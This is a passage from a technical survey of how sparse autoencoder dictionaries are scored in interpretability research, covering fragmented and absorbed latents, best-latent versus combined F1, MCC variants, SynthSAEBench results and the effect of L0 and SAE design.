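| Requiring a minimum precision from each latent | Keeps out most latents that match at random, if they fire often enough | Keeps out latents that are often wrong, not those that rarely fire |
| Subtracting the score of an untrained SAE | Corrects for both kinds of luck, on average | None |

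The four clean L latents pass nearly all of these tests. Together they score 1.0 on held-out data, adding each one raises F1 by at least 0.14, and each has perfect precision. An untrained SAE would score low on the same words, so subtracting that score would change little. The score drops only if the number of latents is limited to three or fewer, and with three it is still 0.86.

The safeguards work better when a concept is split evenly across 40 latents. F1 is 0.14 with a limit of three latents and 0.22 with a limit of five. Requiring each added latent to raise F1 by at least 0.03 would stop the search after 12 latents, at an F1 of 0.46. The ordinary stopping rule would accept all 40, because even the last one raises F1 by about 0.01.

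A precision threshold needs a minimum number of firings, because a latent that fires on a single chess position has perfect precision for every piece on that board. In the Othello test, Cao and colleagues count a latent as precise only if it meets the threshold on at least ten positions.

Different baselines test for different ways a method could score well by chance. The board-game study used a language model with random weights, which shows whether the scores depend on what the model learned, but not whether a random dictionary on the trained model would have scored as well. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their restricted versions with the same data and settings as any new design, repeating the runs where possible, and comparing the results test by test. Their frozen-encoder version is a harder baseline to beat than an untrained SAE because it can still adjust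 its thresholds.

Researchers can see weak features only by scoring them separately. The simplest way is to report the F1 of the best single latent next to the combined F1, as França and colleagues do for images. They interpret two high scores as success, a large gap as a concept that is recoverable but split across several latents, and two low scores as failure. A small gap can also mean that the search missed a good set. Their search, like matching pursuit, adds one group at a time, so it can miss two groups that help only together.

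The two scores also give a minimum for the number of latents in the set. If the combined F1 is 1.0 and the best latent's F1 is F, the set must contain at least 2/F − 1 latents, which is four when F is 0.40 and 39 when F is 0.05. Listing each latent's precision and recall would show whether the set splits the concept evenly or has one good latent and a few that add little.

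## Can single-feature scores reward fragmentation too?

When a dictionary splits a perfect L latent into four equal pieces, the concept's best-latent F1 falls from 1.0 to 0.40. This score averages over concepts and checks which inputs a latent fires on. Other scores that judge latents one at a time average over latents or compare directions instead. Several of these stay the same when a concept breaks apart, and a few go up.

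### Averaging over latents

Suppose a test finds the concept that each latent matches best, records the latent's precision for that concept, and reports the average. A dictionary has ten latents. One fires on every L word and nothing else, so its precision is 1. The other nine have a precision of 0.5, so the average is 0.55.

If the good latent is split into eleven latents that each fire on a different share of the L words, each one has a precision of 1, however few words it fires on. The dictionary now has 20 latents, and their average precision is (11 × 1 + 9 × 0.5)/20 = 0.78. The score has risen by almost half, although the dictionary no longer has a usable L latent.

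Averaging F1 instead of precision usually prevents this. Each of the eleven pieces has an F1 of 2/12 = 0.17. If the other nine latents have an F1 of 0.5, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.32.

Splitting a latent doesn't always lower the average F1, though. If a latent that scores 1.0 is cut into M equal pieces, their F1 scores total 2M/(M + 1). That is an increase of (M − 1)/(M + 1) from M − 1 extra latents, or 1/(M + 1) for each. The average therefore rises if it started below 1/(M + 1), which is 0.33 for a cut into two pieces. For example, if one latent scores 1.0 and nine score 0.1, halving the good one raises the average from 0.19 to 0.20.

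When the width is fixed, each extra piece replaces another latent. Splitting a good latent in two then raises the average F1 if the replaced latent would have scored below the same threshold, 0.33, as it always would if it never fired.

Tests that average explanation scores over latents probably have a similar bias. A latent that fires only on the word "lion" is easier to describe correctly than a broad latent with a few exceptions, so a dictionary of narrow fragments could look more interpretable than one with a single latent per concept.

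### Fragments that share a direction

On synthetic data, researchers can compare a latent's direction with the true feature's direction. The usual measure, cosine similarity, does not depend on when the latent fires. If the four L latents all add the same "begins with L" direction, each has a cosine similarity of 1 with the true feature, even though each fires on only a quarter of the L words. A latent that fired on a single L word could also score 1.

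The opposite mismatch is possible too. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that two latents can have perpendicular directions yet always fire together, even in an SAE that reconstructs its inputs perfectly.

The same paper compares latents by how removing them changes the model's output. If the rest of the model is linear, the similarity between two latents' effects is the similarity of their firing patterns multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the model has transformed them. A complete L latent and a quarter-sized piece with the same direction have a firing similarity of 0.5, so their effects also have a similarity of 0.5, while their directions have a similarity of 1. Comparing effects therefore detects a fragment that comparing directions would miss.

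Fragments in real models point in only partly similar directions, but that can be enough to mislead a test that uses a threshold. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU SAE on the language model Pythia-160M and compared it with their own method, ConSDL, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. One ReLU latent fired on text about baseball. Seven ConSDL latents had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.79 with it but responded to narrower topics, such as team names, pitching and field positions. Any two of the seven fired on mostly different tokens, with an overlap between 0.06 and 0.28, where 1 means identical. A test that accepts any cosine above 0.7 would count all seven as matches for "baseball".

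Choi and colleagues regard the seven latents as finer concepts that the ReLU SAE had lumped together. That may be right, but someone who wanted one baseball latent would call them fragments, and the cosine similarities are consistent with either description.

### One-to-one matching

A stricter approach allows each ground-truth feature only one latent, and each latent only one feature. The SynthSAEBench test by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso computes this one-to-one matching in three steps:

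1. Compute the cosine similarity between every latent's direction and every ground-truth feature's direction, ignoring minus signs.
2. Pair latents with features so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.
3. Average the similarity over the pairs.

The result is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). With L latents and N features, only min(L, N) pairs are possible, and that number is the divisor:

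MCC = (sum of similarities over the pairs) / min(L, N)

The benchmark also reports two scores that don't use the one-to-one matching. For both, each latent takes whichever feature its direction matches best, even if other latents have taken the same one:

- Feature uniqueness is the number of different features that the latents have taken, divided by L.
- Per-latent F1 is each latent's F1 for its feature, averaged over all latents.

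A small example shows how the three scores treat surplus latents. Suppose there are ten ground-truth features with directions at right angles to each other, and every latent points exactly along one of them:

| Dictionary | Latents | MCC | Uniqueness | Per-latent F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five features, one perfect latent each | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two features with a perfect latent each, a third cut into three pieces | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
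| Two features with a perfect latent each, a third with three identical latents | 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Nine features with a perfect latent each, the tenth cut into five pieces | 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

MCC falls in the second and third rows because the dictionary has fewer latents than features. Every latent must then be paired, so two of the three pieces are matched with features they don't resemble. In the last row there are more latents than features, so one piece is paired with the tenth feature and the other four are left unpaired and don't count. Surplus fragments therefore lower MCC only when they take up pairs that other latents could have filled.

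With this divisor, MCC also doesn't penalize missing features. The first dictionary recovers only half of the features and still gets an MCC of 1.00. A dictionary with a single perfect latent would get the same score.

SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features and a recommended SAE size of 4,096 latents, so each surplus fragment does lower an SAE's MCC, but by at most 1/4,096. It would take about 40 surplus fragments to lower the score by 0.01.

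Tests with human labels, by contrast, usually involve far more latents than concepts, as do tests on many simulated datasets with known causes. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of rendered images and videos, has between 3 and 129 known variables per scene. A dictionary with 4,096 latents could split each of those variables into 20 pieces and still get a perfect MCC based on directions and this divisor.

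Uniqueness falls whenever extra latents point at a feature that another latent already matches, whatever the dictionary's width. But it can't exceed N/L when there are more latents than features, and it doesn't measure how good the matches are. If 4,096 latents had random directions and each was equally likely to be closest to any of the 16,384 features, uniqueness would be about 0.88. Because a useless dictionary can score this well, uniqueness can only supplement another score.

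Per-latent F1 penalises a fragment for its low recall but not for being redundant. Three copies of a perfect latent each get an F1 of 1. In a dictionary with many weak latents, adding copies of the best one would easily raise the average F1.

### Results by design

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs on the benchmark, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five runs at each. The data have an L0 of 34. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is.

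| SAE design | MCC and per-latent F1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | In between, and close to each other | In between, and close to each other |
| Matching Pursuit | Poor | Best |

The fifth design, a standard SAE with a penalty on the sum of activations, did badly on all three scores in a version of the test with deeper hierarchies. Matryoshka still led on MCC and F1 when the experimenters varied the correlations, firing rates and hierarchy. It did worse relative to the other designs at low L0, apparently because many of its latents rarely fired.

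Matching Pursuit SAEs show why reconstruction can't replace these scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data more accurately, while the other designs did so less accurately. Yet the MCC and F1 of the Matching Pursuit SAEs fell. They were using the accidental overlaps to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

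MCC and F1 give the same main ranking, but they can move in opposite directions. When the experimenters made each feature's strength vary more from one input to the next, MCC improved and F1 fell, so MCC alone would have made the latents look better when they were becoming worse detectors. The experimenters' explanation is that strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings become hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. When the variation was large, the standard SAE had the best MCC of all designs.

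Linear classifiers that read the activation vectors directly had an average F1 of 0.974, compared with Matryoshka's 0.88. The gap is evidence that SAE latents are imperfect detectors, but its size is hard to interpret. The classifiers' average covers the 4,096 most common features, each with its own tuned threshold, while the SAE's average covers latents, with a threshold of zero. The fixed threshold lowers the SAE's score, but averaging over latents raises it because features without a latent don't reduce the average.

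The benchmark is also a better test of merging than of splitting. Its SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which favors combining several features in one latent over splitting one feature across several. Its designers chose this ratio because they expect SAEs for real language models to have fewer latents than the model has features. Training wider SAEs on the same data and reporting uniqueness alongside MCC would help in studying surplus fragments.

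### Correlating activations instead of directions

The name "mean correlation coefficient" (MCC) also refers to a different calculation. The version that Joshi and colleagues tested measures the similarity between a learned unit and a true factor by correlating their values across inputs. Like the other version, it pairs units with factors one to one, then averages over the pairs. This version can be called activation MCC, and the other direction MCC.

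Activation MCC does fall when the best latent covers only part of a concept. If 4% of words begin with L and a latent fires on a quarter of those words and no others, its correlation with the concept is 0.49. For a rare concept split into M equal pieces, each piece's correlation is roughly 1/√M, which falls more slowly than its F1 of 2/(M + 1). With 40 pieces, the correlation is about 0.15 and the F1 is 0.05. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, activation MCC fell from about 0.85 when each factor was spread over two units to about 0.65 when it was spread over ten.

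Extra copies did not affect the score because they stayed unpaired. Missing factors did not affect it either, and a code that kept only one of ten factors scored 1.0.

A more serious problem arises when the concepts themselves are correlated. Take two factors x and y with equal variance, and two units that mix them:

unit 1 = 3x + 2y

unit 2 = 2x + 3y

Neither unit represents a single factor. If the correlation between x and y is ρ, the correlation between unit 1 and x is (3 + 2ρ)/√(13 + 12ρ), and by symmetry unit 2 has the same correlation with y. Activation MCC is therefore 0.83 when the factors are independent, 0.92 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9. The score rises only because the factors become more correlated in the data, since the units mix them in the same way each time.

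Joshi and colleagues prove that in the mixed codes they analysed, activation MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the concepts becomes perfect, whether positive or negative. In their experiments, mixed codes scored up to 0.97. Concepts that people label in text are often correlated, such as "is a name" and "begins with a capital letter". A high activation MCC on such a pair doesn't show that either concept has its own latent.

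Small test sets also inflate the score, because the matching selects correlations that are high by chance. Pure noise scored 0.83 with only two test inputs per learned unit. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random code of the same size, and they distrust activation MCC with fewer than ten inputs per unit. Few tests of wide SAEs on hand-labelled data would meet that standard.

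Correlations between features affect direction MCC only by changing what the SAE learns. In SynthSAEBench, stronger correlations slightly lowered per-latent F1 and had mixed effects on direction MCC.

### Two recovery scores and the duplicates

Choi and colleagues used both calculations on synthetic data. They call the direction version "decoder cosine similarity" and use "MCC" only for the activation version, which they compute on pairs matched by direction. In one setting with about 6,000 equally common features, they trained ReLU SAEs with as many latents as features. Direction MCC was 0.97 and activation MCC was 0.78. The SAEs also had about 44 near-duplicates.

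The 44 duplicates are far too few to explain the gap of 0.19. They could share a direction and divide its cases between them, but even if all 44 had an activation correlation of zero, they would lower the average over some 6,000 pairs by less than 0.01.

Choi and colleagues found the main cause by keeping the learned directions and discarding the encoder. For each input, they searched for the sparse activations that best reconstructed it from those directions. Activation MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.96, even though every duplicate remained. So the SAE had learned good directions, but its encoder was calculating the activations badly. The encoder's errors matter to anyone who relies on when a latent fires, but direction MCC did not reveal them.

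Duplicates matter much more when the reference is another trained SAE. Researchers studying real models often train an SAE twice and match the two dictionaries. Suppose each run has ten latents. Six have a counterpart in the other run with a similarity of 0.9, and the other four have a best match of only 0.2, so the average is 0.62. If the four unstable latents in each run were replaced with copies of stable ones, the copies would match each other and the average would rise to 0.9. One-to-one matching doesn't prevent this, because both dictionaries contain copies that can be paired.

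Choi and colleagues observed this inflation when they ran their method without its penalty on similar latents. For the image model CLIP, removing near-duplicates eliminated 41% of the latents and lowered the direction agreement between runs from 0.85 to 0.78. For Pythia-160M, it eliminated 29% and lowered agreement from 0.84 to 0.79.

Their synthetic results include a more extreme case, with about 12,000 features, some far more common than others. Matching Pursuit SAEs had a direction MCC of only 0.19 against the ground truth, when random directions would get about 0.15. Yet the direction agreement between runs was 0.60, and each dictionary had about 2,200 duplicates. The experiment doesn't isolate how much of the 0.60 came from duplicates, but it shows that two runs can agree well on directions when both have failed to find the features. The activation agreement between the same runs was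 0.05, so correlating activations would have revealed the failure.

### High scores with a consistent gap

Even the best-latent F1 can miss absorption, because it depends only on how many errors a latent makes, not on which cases it gets wrong. Suppose 12 of the 400 L words in a test set are "London". One latent fires on every L word except "London", and another misses 12 of the 400 at random. Both have a recall of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.98. In a search for place names that begin with L, the first latent would always miss London, while the second would usually catch it. Averaging F1 over all 26 letters would make absorption even harder to detect.

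Calculating recall separately for each common word would expose the fragmentation, since recall for "London" would be zero. This requires enough examples of each word, because recall for a word that occurs only once can only be 0 or 1.

In the earlier calculation, "short" made up 1% of inputs and other S words 6%, and the "short" latent had absorbed the S direction. This absorption lowers direction MCC, one of the SynthSAEBench scores, but only through the "short" latent, which took over cases from the S latent. The S latent still points exactly along its feature, so its cosine is 1. The "short" latent points halfway between "short" and "begins with S", with a cosine of 0.71 to each. Direction MCC for the pair is therefore 0.85.

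Uniqueness and per-latent F1 depend on which feature the "short" latent is slightly closer to, even though each latent fires on the same inputs either way. If it is closer to "short", each latent is matched to a different feature, uniqueness is 1.0, and the average F1 is 0.96. If it is closer to "begins with S", both latents are matched to that feature. The "short" latent is then scored as a poor S detector with an F1 of 0.25, which lowers the average F1 to 0.59, and uniqueness drops to 0.5.

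### How each score responds

The table starts from a dictionary with a perfect latent for one concept. In the first two columns of results, the dictionary gains three latents because the concept's latent either splits into four equal pieces with the same direction or gains three exact copies. The averages are 0.5 before the change. In the last column, the width stays the same and a more specific latent absorbs some of the concept's cases, as in the "short" example.

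| Score | Four pure pieces | Three exact copies | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-latent F1 | Falls, from 1.0 to 0.40 | Stays the same | Falls slightly |
| Average precision over latents | Rises | Rises | Stays the same |
| Average F1 over latents | Falls, but would rise from a starting average below 0.2 | Rises | Falls, sometimes sharply |
| Cosine of the concept's best latent | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |
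| Direction MCC, fewer latents than features | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Direction MCC, more latents than features and all features matched | Stays the same | Stays the same | Falls |
| Uniqueness | Falls | Falls | Stays the same, or falls if the specific latent leans towards the general feature |
| Activation MCC, more latents than concepts | Falls, from 1.0 to about 0.49 for this concept | Stays the same | Falls slightly |

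## Is a split concept a fault of the dictionary, the training or the label?

Four latents might share the words that begin with L for several reasons. The language model may have four separate features that people happen to group under one label. The training loss may have favoured splitting a single feature. Or the researchers may have trained the SAE with too few active latents per input. The best single latent scores 0.4 in every case, but training another SAE won't help if the label is the problem.

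### When the label is too coarse

The label is probably at fault when the pieces are sensible subcases, such as lowercase l and capital L. Replacing "begins with L" with two narrower labels would give each latent a good score. But relabelling could give any dictionary a good score. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* that the inputs on which a latent fires always form a perfect label for it, so a useful label must also be simple. Relabelling is a fair test only if people write down the subcases before they look at the latents.

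It would help to know which units the model itself uses, and some researchers hoped a large enough SAE would find them. Leask and colleagues call such units canonical, meaning that the set is unique and complete and that no unit in it breaks down into smaller ones. They tested this on SAEs for GPT-2 Small.

To test completeness, they added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the reconstruction improved. They compared an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768 and found that 657 of the larger SAE's latents, including one that fires on "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such latents usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Adding latents that did have a close counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. Some of these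 resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, which suggested that they were combinations of them.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations directly by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE instead of on the model's activations. This "meta-SAE" represented each direction with about four of its 2,304 latents. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE.

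On this evidence, a dictionary's width affects how finely it divides concepts. A small SAE might have one latent for scientists where a large one has latents for individual scientists, each containing some of the "scientist" direction. A best-latent score then partly measures whether the labels are as fine-grained as the dictionary. The larger SAE would score better on names of individual people, and the smaller one would probably score better on "scientist". Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. For scoring, using labels at several levels of detail is safer, because if a dictionary scores badly at every level, a coarse label can't be the reason.

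The evidence that large SAEs recombine smaller units is incomplete, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

### One attribute in ten or more pieces

In one case from Makelov and colleagues, the split is harder to blame on the label. They gave GPT-2 Small sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attribute of these sentences is whether the correct answer is the first or second name.

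To check that the model uses this attribute, they averaged the model's activations over all sentences with the same name order and subtracted the overall average, which gave one direction for each order. They then swapped one direction for the other inside the model. In more than 80% of cases, the model gave the same answer as when they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence with the opposite order. The attribute therefore has a simple form in the model, and two latents could represent it.

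The SAEs that Makelov and colleagues trained on these sentences didn't learn those two latents. In one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, the SAEs spread the attribute over ten or more latents. Each fired on a small group of sentences with the same name order, and the groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. The SAEs captured other information in the same head poorly. Across a wide range of settings, they never had latents that detected the repeated name ("John" in the example) with an F1 above 0.5 for more than 22 of the dataset's 216 names.

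When Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training data, the new SAEs learned similar pieces more often than expected by chance, so randomness in training doesn't fully explain the split.

They also reproduced the effect in a toy model. Each data point belonged to one of two equally common groups, whose centres lay on opposite sides of the origin at a distance of 2. The points varied randomly around their group's centre, with a variance of 1 in each of the 100 dimensions. An SAE with only two latents learned approximately one per group when the sparsity penalty had a suitable weight. But an SAE with 1,000 suitably chosen random directions achieved a lower loss than the best such two-latent solution at every penalty weight they tested.

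This is probably because the difference between the centres is small compared with the random variation. The average squared length of a data point is 104, of which the distance to the centre contributes 4 and the random variation 100. Two latents along the line between the centres can account for at most 5 of the 104. The loss counts all the remaining variation as error, so any latent that captures a little of it is worth having, even if it corresponds to nothing a person would recognise.

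If ten latents each fired on a different tenth of the sentences with one name order, and on no other sentences, each would have an F1 of 0.18 and the set would score 1.0. For anyone who wants units with a meaning, the low score describes this dictionary better, because the high score shows only that the information is still there. Makelov and colleagues caution that such a split isn't necessarily a failure, since a yes-or-no attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the model's activations. That argument defends the SAE as a compact code, but it doesn't make any one of the ten latents easier to explain.

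For names, the combined score is easier to defend. Makelov and colleagues describe a hypothetical dictionary in which each latent stands for a pair of names and each name belongs to two pairs. "Mary" might activate one latent for Mary and John and another for Mary and Anna. If all names are equally common, either latent has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for "Mary", so its F1 is 0.67. Requiring both to fire (the "all fire" rule) raises F1 to 1.0, while the "any fires" rule lowers it to 0.5. They report that their SAEs resembled this dictionary more than the other hypothetical ones they considered. A combined score of 1.0 is reasonable here because each latent has a simple meaning and a simple rule joins them, provided the test allows "all fire".

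### Losses that ignore the shape of a concept

Two papers from 2026 trace fragmentation to particular assumptions in the standard SAE and propose changes to remove them.

Many vision models cut an image into a grid of patches and compute an activation vector for each patch. An SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling the patches would not change it. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, argue that this makes fragmentation likely. A latent for an object often has holes in its activation map, and different latents may fire on neighbouring patches of the same surface. The loss does not favour one latent that covers a whole region over several that cover scattered parts of it. Yet neighbouring patches are related. In the vision model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random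 patches from the same image.

Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides the dictionary into two parts. Latents in the first part represent what a patch shares with its neighbours, and the loss penalises changes in them from one patch to the next. The second part represents what is left over, such as edges and small objects, and the loss penalises its latents for staying the same across patches.

Mencattini and colleagues tested both kinds of SAE on photographs with labelled regions. For each class of object or surface, they divided the F1 of the best latent by the F1 of a linear classifier. The spatial version raised this ratio from 57.5% to 65.4% for Top-K SAEs, and also raised it for the other three designs tested. Its reconstruction was worse, mainly in fine detail. The standard SAE explained a larger share of the variance, by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by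 0.37 for those that change fastest.

Some of the gain may come from the encoder, because Spatial-SAE takes the surrounding patches as input and an ordinary SAE takes only one patch. Tests on synthetic data suggest that the new penalty also helps. Adding it to an otherwise identical two-part model raised F1 in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

Features that need more than one dimension cause a different problem, according to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. In some language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle. A latent has only one direction, so alone it can accurately reconstruct only points near that direction.

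Covering a circle of radius 1 takes 32 latents if only one fires at a time and the error may be at most 0.1. Each latent can reconstruct points within 5.7 degrees of its direction, because the sine of 5.7 degrees is 0.1. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right could reconstruct every point exactly if two fired together, but the sparsity penalty would be larger. A point halfway between "up" and "right" would need two activations of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while a latent pointing straight at it would need a single activation of 1.

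The paper proves a general version of this argument. If a single latent must represent the feature on each input, the number of latents required grows exponentially with the feature's dimension. Adding an intermediate direction to the compact set also lowers the penalised loss. If 32 latents divided the cases of a circular concept equally, the best of them would have an F1 of only 0.06.

The proposed remedy makes a group of latents the basic unit. Each group switches on or off as a whole, and the loss doesn't penalize individual activations within an active group. A separate penalty discourages unneeded dimensions in each group. In GPT-2, one group of six directions responds to days, months and years, which ordinary SAEs had spread over 35 latents.

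The paper also compared six designs that it trained on the same GPT-2 data for the same number of tokens. Absorption comes from the first-letter test, and the explanation score measures how well a language model's descriptions of the units predict where they fire:

| Design | Mean absorption | Explanation score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.267 | 0.710 | 1.000 |
| JumpReLU | 0.553 | 0.698 | 1.000 |
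| Gated | 0.240 | 0.669 | 1.000 |
| BatchTopK | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.993 |
| Top-K | 0.114 | 0.831 | 0.993 |
| Groups of latents | 0.046 | 0.833 | 0.989 |

Top-K is the fairest baseline because the group design also keeps only the most active units. Compared with Top-K, grouping more than halved absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse. Part of the drop in absorption may be because a dictionary divided into groups has fewer separate units that could fire in place of another.

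Grouping also makes a best-latent score harder to distinguish from a combined-set score. If a group counts as one unit, scoring the best unit means scoring a set of latents. But training has already fixed that set, so there is no search over combinations, which removes many of the chances to match a label by luck. However, the group for time expressions is not a detector for "Monday". To get one, someone would have to find the right direction inside the group, and the paper acknowledges that its method doesn't provide an interpretable set of directions there.

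### Too few active latents

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that much splitting goes away in larger SAEs with suitable settings. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, with only a few active on any input. From this they prove the "recovery principle", which states that an SAE with a suitable L0 learns the most common features, and a larger SAE keeps those and adds rarer ones. If a general latent disappears as the dictionary grows, it should therefore return in a still larger one.

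The theorem guarantees that a dictionary of m latents contains a feature if that feature is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features outside the top m put together. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i² and the constant is 1, a dictionary with 131,072 latents is guaranteed to contain only about 360 features. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

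Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained Top-K SAEs at nine widths, from 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. We would expect far fewer matches if larger dictionaries simply broke old latents into smaller ones.

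They then computed best-latent F1 on held-out data for word prefixes, cities and species, each labelled at broad and narrow levels. At every level, the average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths.

The prefix "a" shows a general latent disappearing and coming back. The table gives the share of texts with four narrower prefixes on which the best latent for "a" fired in SAEs for one of the models:

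| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired in place of the general "a" latent in most of those cases, and their directions included part of the direction for "a". At a width of 131,072, the narrower latents remained, but the general latent fired alongside them.

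Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with the example of pets, where the model has one feature for "pet", one for "dog" and one for "cat". An SAE with only one latent for these features learns a mixture that fires on every pet. With two latents, the best solution is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, but then two latents have to fire on every dog or cat. If the SAE can't use two active latents on those inputs, training favors the two mixtures even when the dictionary has room for a third latent.

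In the "a" example, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents.

That finding makes their other results harder to interpret. Their SAEs had 32 active latents at the four smallest widths, 64 at the next three and 128 at the two largest, which also had the best F1. The general latent for "a" may therefore have returned because of the higher L0 rather than the greater width. If so, users who can't use a very wide SAE may be able to get much of the benefit by raising L0.

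Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, had already shown on synthetic data that a wrong L0 produces wrong latents. In their smallest test, the data had five features, of which two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction.

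With 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an L0 of 5 made every latent incorrect, while an L0 of 18 left many of them correct. The incorrect latents gave a better reconstruction than the true features at the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 compared with 4.88. Anyone choosing between SAEs by reconstruction error would have picked the wrong one.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a way to find a suitable L0 without labels. A latent that represents a single feature should have almost no overlap with most inputs, because most inputs don't contain that feature. They therefore measure how strongly the dictionary's directions overlap with arbitrary inputs and look for the L0 where this overlap is smallest. In the synthetic data, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, it was at the L0 where sparse probes performed best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs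 have an L0 that is too low.

The combinations that Leask and colleagues found may have the same cause. Their widest dictionary had 128 times as many latents as their narrowest, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. A tight limit would encourage latents such as "Einstein", because bundling several properties into one latent reduces the number of active latents. Retraining the wide GPT-2 SAEs with a higher L0 and decomposing their directions again would test this.

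Best-latent F1 is the better score for detecting a fault in the settings. It fell for "a" at the middle widths, where scoring a combined set would have hidden the problem. At 2,048 latents, adding the three narrower latents to the general one would still have caught at least 78% of the cases for each prefix in the table. Anyone comparing SAE designs should also tune L0 for each one first, since a design can otherwise score badly only because its L0 was wrong.

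### Splits that remain at a higher L0

A higher L0 doesn't remove every split. The first-letter study found absorption in every SAE it tested, though many of those may have had too low an L0. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* provides stronger evidence, reporting a mean absorption of 24% in a standard SAE for Mistral-7B even with an L0 of 285. But this is only one SAE, and nobody knows the right L0 for that model.

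How an SAE enforces sparsity probably matters too. The calculation for the word "short" showed that absorption lowers the penalty on activations, so training with such a penalty favors absorption however small the penalty's weight is. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty. If its limit lets both latents fire, it can reconstruct "short" perfectly with or without absorption, so training doesn't favor absorption. This could explain why a higher limit was enough for Peng and colleagues, who used Top-K SAEs. It also fits the comparison on GPT-2, where Top-K and BatchTopK had less absorption than the other three standard designs.

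But even a generous limit may not be enough, because the number of features varies between inputs and some inputs will exceed almost any limit. The SAE's design also matters, since Matryoshka SAEs had far less absorption than BatchTopK SAEs of the same width in tests by Jin and colleagues. The split that Makelov and colleagues found in name order may be even harder to remove, because in their toy model no penalty weight made two latents the better choice.

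Raising L0 also has a drawback, because latents in dense SAEs tend to fire on many inputs where the concept is absent. Recall alone would therefore favour an L0 that is too high, whereas F1 also counts these false firings.

Most people use public SAEs and can't retrain them, but some collections include SAEs with several L0 values for the same layer and width. If the best-latent F1 for "begins with L" is low at one L0 and high at another, the L0 setting is the likely cause. If it stays low at every L0 while a small set of latents scores well, the label or the training loss is the more likely cause. A list of subcases written in advance can help distinguish these two. The label is more likely responsible if the latents match the listed subcases, and the loss if they fire on arbitrary groups of L words.

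## Which score predicts true recovery and causal effect?

The same dictionary can have a low best-latent score and a high combined-set score, and both can be accurate. Researchers can choose between the scores by checking which one predicts an outcome that neither measures. On synthetic data, that outcome can be how well an SAE has learned the true features. On a real model, it can be whether latents respond when someone changes the concept in the input, or whether changing the latents changes the model's output as intended.

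### Probe accuracy and the true features

In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of SAEBench that compares probes of different sizes against known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Each of the audit's 92 yes-or-no tasks tests for either a single active ground-truth feature or a combination of two or three, joined by "and" or "or". The combinations imitate concepts such as "capital L or lowercase l".

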